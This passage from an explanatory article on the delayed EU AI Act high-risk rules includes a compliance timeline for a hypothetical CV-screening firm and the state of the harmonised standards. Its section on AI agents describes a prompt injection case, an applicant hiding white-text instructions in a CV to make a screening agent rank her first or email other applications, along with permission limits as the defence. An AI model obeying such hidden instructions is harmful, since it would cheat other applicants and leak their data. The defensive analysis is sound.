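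The companies could fairly say that "reasonable and adequate" is as vague as the high-risk requirements they had complained about. The legislators tried to limit the burden by explaining in the amendment's recitals that safeguards should match the state of the art and suit the particular system, including how its provider releases it. That matters for open-source models, whose developers cannot control every copy. The legislators also confirm in the recitals that companies may still develop the underlying technical capabilities. The remaining uncertainty seems easier to justify here than for a CV tool, because the harm is severe and many of the safeguards already exist.

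### Verdicts on the amendment

Lawyers who advise companies mostly see the amendment as a delay. White & Case welcomed the certainty of fixed dates but told clients that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". Cooley called it "targeted relief, not a general reset". Raposo was more critical and judged that Brussels had only gained more time.

Opponents of the delay, such as Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, thought companies had gained much more, because the exemption for existing products could keep many systems outside the rules permanently.

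Both views are partly right about the amendment. Raposo is largely right about a company that launches a CV tool in 2028, which will face almost the same requirements as in the 2024 text. But a company that launches one in 2027 and never redesigns it may avoid those requirements altogether, a far greater benefit than a sixteen-month delay. The signatories did not mention this exemption in their letter, and it may be the most valuable thing they received.

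The chief executives got less of the "decisive pivot" they wanted in EU digital law. Many of the overlaps companies complain about are between the AI Act and the EU's privacy rules, and the separate bill to change those rules was still being negotiated when the AI amendment entered into force.

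## Preparing for the new dates

Suppose the company that makes the CV-screening tool has about 50 employees, one product and no quality management system. It builds the tool on another company's language model and plans to release a redesigned version in December 2027, so it cannot rely on the exemption for systems already on the market. On 6 December 2026, it has 361 days until the Annex III rules start on 2 December 2027.

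### A schedule for the CV firm

The Act does not specify how long each step should take, so the durations below are assumptions for a firm of this size, counted back from the deadline.

| Step | Assumed duration | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Settle whether the tool is high-risk and who its provider is | 25 days | 6 December 2026 |
| Set up quality and risk management | 16 weeks | 31 December 2026 |
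| Test the data and the tool's performance | 16 weeks | 22 April 2027 |
| Complete the technical documentation | 8 weeks | 12 August 2027 |
| Carry out the conformity assessment | 6 weeks | 7 October 2027 |
| Sign the declaration, add the CE mark and register | 2 weeks | 18 November 2027 |

The schedule fills the whole period. Its total length is close to the year of preparation that Pouget and colleagues recommend. The firm can gain some time by overlapping steps, for example by collecting test data while it writes its procedures.

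This firm can classify its software quickly. The European Commission's public guide to the Act gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system, and the exemption for narrow tasks does not apply because the tool profiles applicants. A firm whose software only rearranges CVs into a common layout has a harder decision, and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for the guidelines meant to help. That firm should write down its reasoning early.

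The CV firm is the provider because it sells the tool under its own name, even though it did not develop the language model. It will need information about the model that only the developer has. Article 25, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will give. The firm should start negotiating in December, because a large model company has little reason to hurry for a small customer. The firm can already ask for the basic documentation that GPAI providers owe to companies building on their models.

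The quality management system comes next because the later steps follow its procedures. It is also the only subject with a finished harmonised standard, EN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a service that tracks digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. Marcelin and Killmayer give October as the publication date, when the presumption of conformity began. The standard is for AI providers in any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

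The Act lists thirteen things a quality management system must cover, including design controls, data management, incident reporting and who is responsible for what. Following EN 18286 helps the firm show that it has such a system, but not that the tool itself is fair or accurate. As a small company, the firm may be able to use the simplified version, but it should not wait for the Commission's guidelines on that version.

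For risk management, the firm lists the ways the tool could harm people. The tool might mark down applicants with career breaks, which would disadvantage many mothers, or recruiters might approve its rankings without reading them. The firm then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, chooses a measure to reduce it, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Act requires the firm to set its metrics and thresholds before it tests the tool. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of male applicants and 21% of equally qualified female applicants, a ratio of 0.7. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the AI Act sets no such threshold and the European standard on bias is unfinished. The firm therefore has to choose a threshold and defend it. It should also plan for a second round of tests, since a first version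 can fail, as Autischer and colleagues found with their own program.

The technical documentation describes the tool's design, data, tests and human oversight. Much of what the Act requires is paperwork rather than engineering. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, splits Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 requirements. Four raters classified each one, and only a minority directly addressed risks specific to AI. Most required a process or a document. But requirements differ greatly in the work they involve. Adding the provider's contact details to the instructions takes a minute, while showing that the training data are representative can take months.

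In the conformity assessment, the firm checks that its quality management system meets the Act, that the documentation shows that the tool does as well, and that the firm developed the tool as the documentation describes. No outside assessor is involved, but it makes sense to give the job to someone who did not build the tool. If this person finds a fault in the data in October 2027, the firm will probably miss the deadline. It could then keep selling the old version with its design unchanged, but it could not lawfully launch the new one.

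### Building on drafts or waiting for final standards

The hardest choice for the firm is whether to start with draft standards or wait for the final ones. The table shows the published plans for three of the missing standards. The last column is based on the assumption that the Commission will take 94 days to cite each one, as it did for EN 18286.

| Standard | Public enquiry began | Publication | Citation |
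|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 30 October 2025 | 12 July 2026 (adopted) | 14 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 (planned) | 16 April 2027 (estimate) |
| Risk management | 7 May 2026 | 30 March 2027 (planned) | 2 July 2027 (estimate) |
| Logging | 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 (planned) | 1 September 2027 (estimate) |

The planned dates come from the catalogue entries for three CEN-CENELEC drafts: *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* on logging. All three dates fall after the last quarter of 2026, the target the standards bodies set in October 2025. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, also listed standards on transparency, human oversight, bias and data quality as still under development in July.

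Standards can come out earlier or later than their catalogue dates. The entry for the quality-management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), gave 31 January 2027, but the standard came out more than six months earlier. The risk-management standard may be late. Germany's enquiry on the draft ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN (2026). EN 18286 was adopted about six months after its enquiry ended. At that pace, the risk-management standard would come out in May 2027 and receive its citation in August.

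If the firm waited until 2 July for a cited risk-management standard, it would have about 22 weeks to do work that the schedule spreads over 48. If it waited for the logging standard, it would have 13 weeks.

Buying a draft standard costs far less than setting up a quality management system. DIN sells the risk-management draft from €173.40. Drafts can also reveal design decisions that are expensive to change later. Under the logging draft, for instance, if a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must arrange to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. Losing a job opportunity is arguably irreversible, and an applicant may not suspect discrimination for a long time, so the CV firm might need to keep logs longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

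The shortcuts the standards bodies took in 2025 strengthen the case for using drafts, because a standard that skips the formal vote should closely resemble its draft. But according to CEN-CENELEC, the committee will start on a revised version immediately after publication, so a firm that meets the first version could soon have to update its work. The law firm CMS warns that the shortcuts make the standards' content and timing less certain in the near term.

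The main drawback of a draft standard is that it gives no presumption of conformity, and it can still change. According to Nannini and colleagues, one draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight together in January 2026. By July the committee had split these subjects into three standards. A firm that had organised its documentation around the January draft would have had to rearrange it.

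Building now is the better choice for this firm. The Act's requirements are fixed, the quality-management standard is available, and most of the early work will be useful whatever the other standards contain. The firm should keep its thresholds and document templates easy to change, and compare them with each final standard when it appears. Waiting makes more sense for a company with a mature quality management system and a product it does not plan to redesign, because it has less to build and may be exempt.

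### Common errors

A company can easily mistake the amendment for a general pause and write a compliance plan with only one date, 2 December 2027. That plan would leave out the rules that already apply, including those on interview chatbots, emotion recognition at work and staff training.

Regulators are also continuing to prepare for enforcement during the delay. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the AI Board, where national authorities coordinate, discussed enforcement priorities, recent incidents and conformity assessment on 17 September. The agenda is weak evidence that enforcement will be strict.

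Companies can also make the opposite mistake and plan around the old dates. A September 2026 study by Schnitzer and colleagues still gives August 2026 and August 2027 as the dates for the high-risk rules. A firm that relies on such guidance may rush work it has another year to do properly.

The Luxembourg data sheet counts 44 published standards from the international AI committee and 18 from the European one. Of these, only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with the Act, so a company that follows only the others does not get that presumption.

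The most expensive mistake may be to become a provider by accident. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways a customer can do this: selling or using a bought system under its own brand, substantially modifying it, or putting it to a new, high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules apply, each could catch a customer of the CV firm or one of its rivals:

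- A recruitment agency puts its own logo on the CV tool. The Act lets the two companies agree by contract to divide the duties differently, so the agency should check the contract before it adds the logo.
- An employer retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions, which may count as a substantial modification if the original provider did not plan for it.
- A personnel department uses a general chatbot to rank applicants. The chatbot's developer did not intend it for hiring, so the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system without buying any recruitment software.

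The third case is the hardest to spot because there is no purchase order. A company can look for it by asking recruiters which AI tools they use and what instructions they have saved in them. Buying from a reputable supplier does not remove the risk because, as Mills notes, deployers cannot transfer their duties to a vendor.

### The gap for AI agents

The CV firm's redesigned tool may do more than rank applicants. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, schedule interviews through a calendar, draft rejection emails and interview applicants by chat. The AI Act does not define "agent", but its broad definition of an AI system covers agents. An agent that ranks applicants is high-risk, just as a simpler ranking tool is.

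The standards are less suited to agents than the Act is. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They also cite a report by The Future Society, which concluded that the coming standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. However, they report that the draft risk-management standard requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is.

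The cybersecurity draft of May 2026 has a short section on threats to generative models, but its table of contents has no section on agents or the tools they use. Nannini and colleagues say that much of the evidence on attacks against agents appeared too late for the drafting. An applicant could, for example, hide an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white background, telling the agent that reads it to rank her first or email her the other applications. Nannini and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's permissions outside the language model. The email software would then refuse to send applications to an outside address, even if the model followed the hidden instruction.

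Agents can also change their behaviour after sale, for example by storing memories of earlier tasks. At some point this drift could amount to a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its drift cannot be traced. To limit and trace drift, the CV firm could keep the model version fixed, record every action the agent takes and clear its memory between vacancies. The logging draft would help because it covers events that may indicate a substantial modification.

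Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with a full inventory of what the agent does, which data and systems it can access, and whom it affects. The firm can do this in the first weeks without any standard. If it finds that the agent can reject applicants by email without a recruiter's approval, it may be simpler to remove that function than to prove it safe by December 2027.

### Will the dates hold?

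Another delay would require another amendment. No government or large business association appears to have called publicly for a further delay by early December 2026. But if the standards were late again, supporters of a delay could repeat the argument that led to the first one.

The German digital association Bitkom asked in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* for 24 more months before the high-risk rules apply, because the standards were late. The amendment gave Annex III systems 16 months. Industry could also ask for the remaining eight, which would move the start date for these systems to 2 August 2028, when the Annex I rules start. A single date for both groups would be an easy compromise to propose.

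A second delay could come as a separate bill or through the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of how the EU's digital rules work together. Virkkunen sends Parliament and the Council an annual report on this work, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. The wider review is poorly suited to an urgent delay because a large bill would reopen disputes about much more than dates.

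Little time remains for a second amendment. The first took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose the next one by 27 March 2027, three days before the planned publication of the risk-management standard, and so before it knew whether the standard was late. The Commission could wait until early October to propose a bill that changed only the dates, if the bill passed in seven weeks as the sustainability delay did.

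The standards will probably be incomplete on 2 December 2027. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, any draft that enters enquiry after 18 December 2026 will miss the deadline. The European Commission says it is trying to attract more experts through StandICT, which has given over €7 million to more than 900 people. It says the next call will focus on AI, but new experts can do little for drafts that have to be finished within months.

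The Annex III date will probably hold even if the standards are late. Harmonised standards have been late before, as the standards expert Adam Leon Smith notes, and the Commission can fill gaps with guidelines or common specifications. Legislators chose fixed dates to give companies certainty, and they would lose credibility by moving them again. Still, a short extension is a serious possibility if the standards on risk, data and bias are all missing next summer.

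The CV firm should plan for December 2027 even though the date may move, because it cannot launch its new version if the date holds and it has not prepared. If it prepares and the date does move, it will have paid for some upkeep earlier than necessary.

By mid-2027, several signs would make a second delay more likely:

- The risk-management standard is still unpublished at the end of June, or the Commission has found that it cannot cite it.
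- The drafts on bias and data quality have not completed their public enquiries.
- The Commission has neither started on common specifications nor issued guidelines to cover the missing standards.
- Several governments ask for more time at a meeting of digital ministers, as they did in June 2025.
- Commission officials stop ruling out a delay and start making the dates depend on whether the standards are ready, as Virkkunen did five months before the first proposal.
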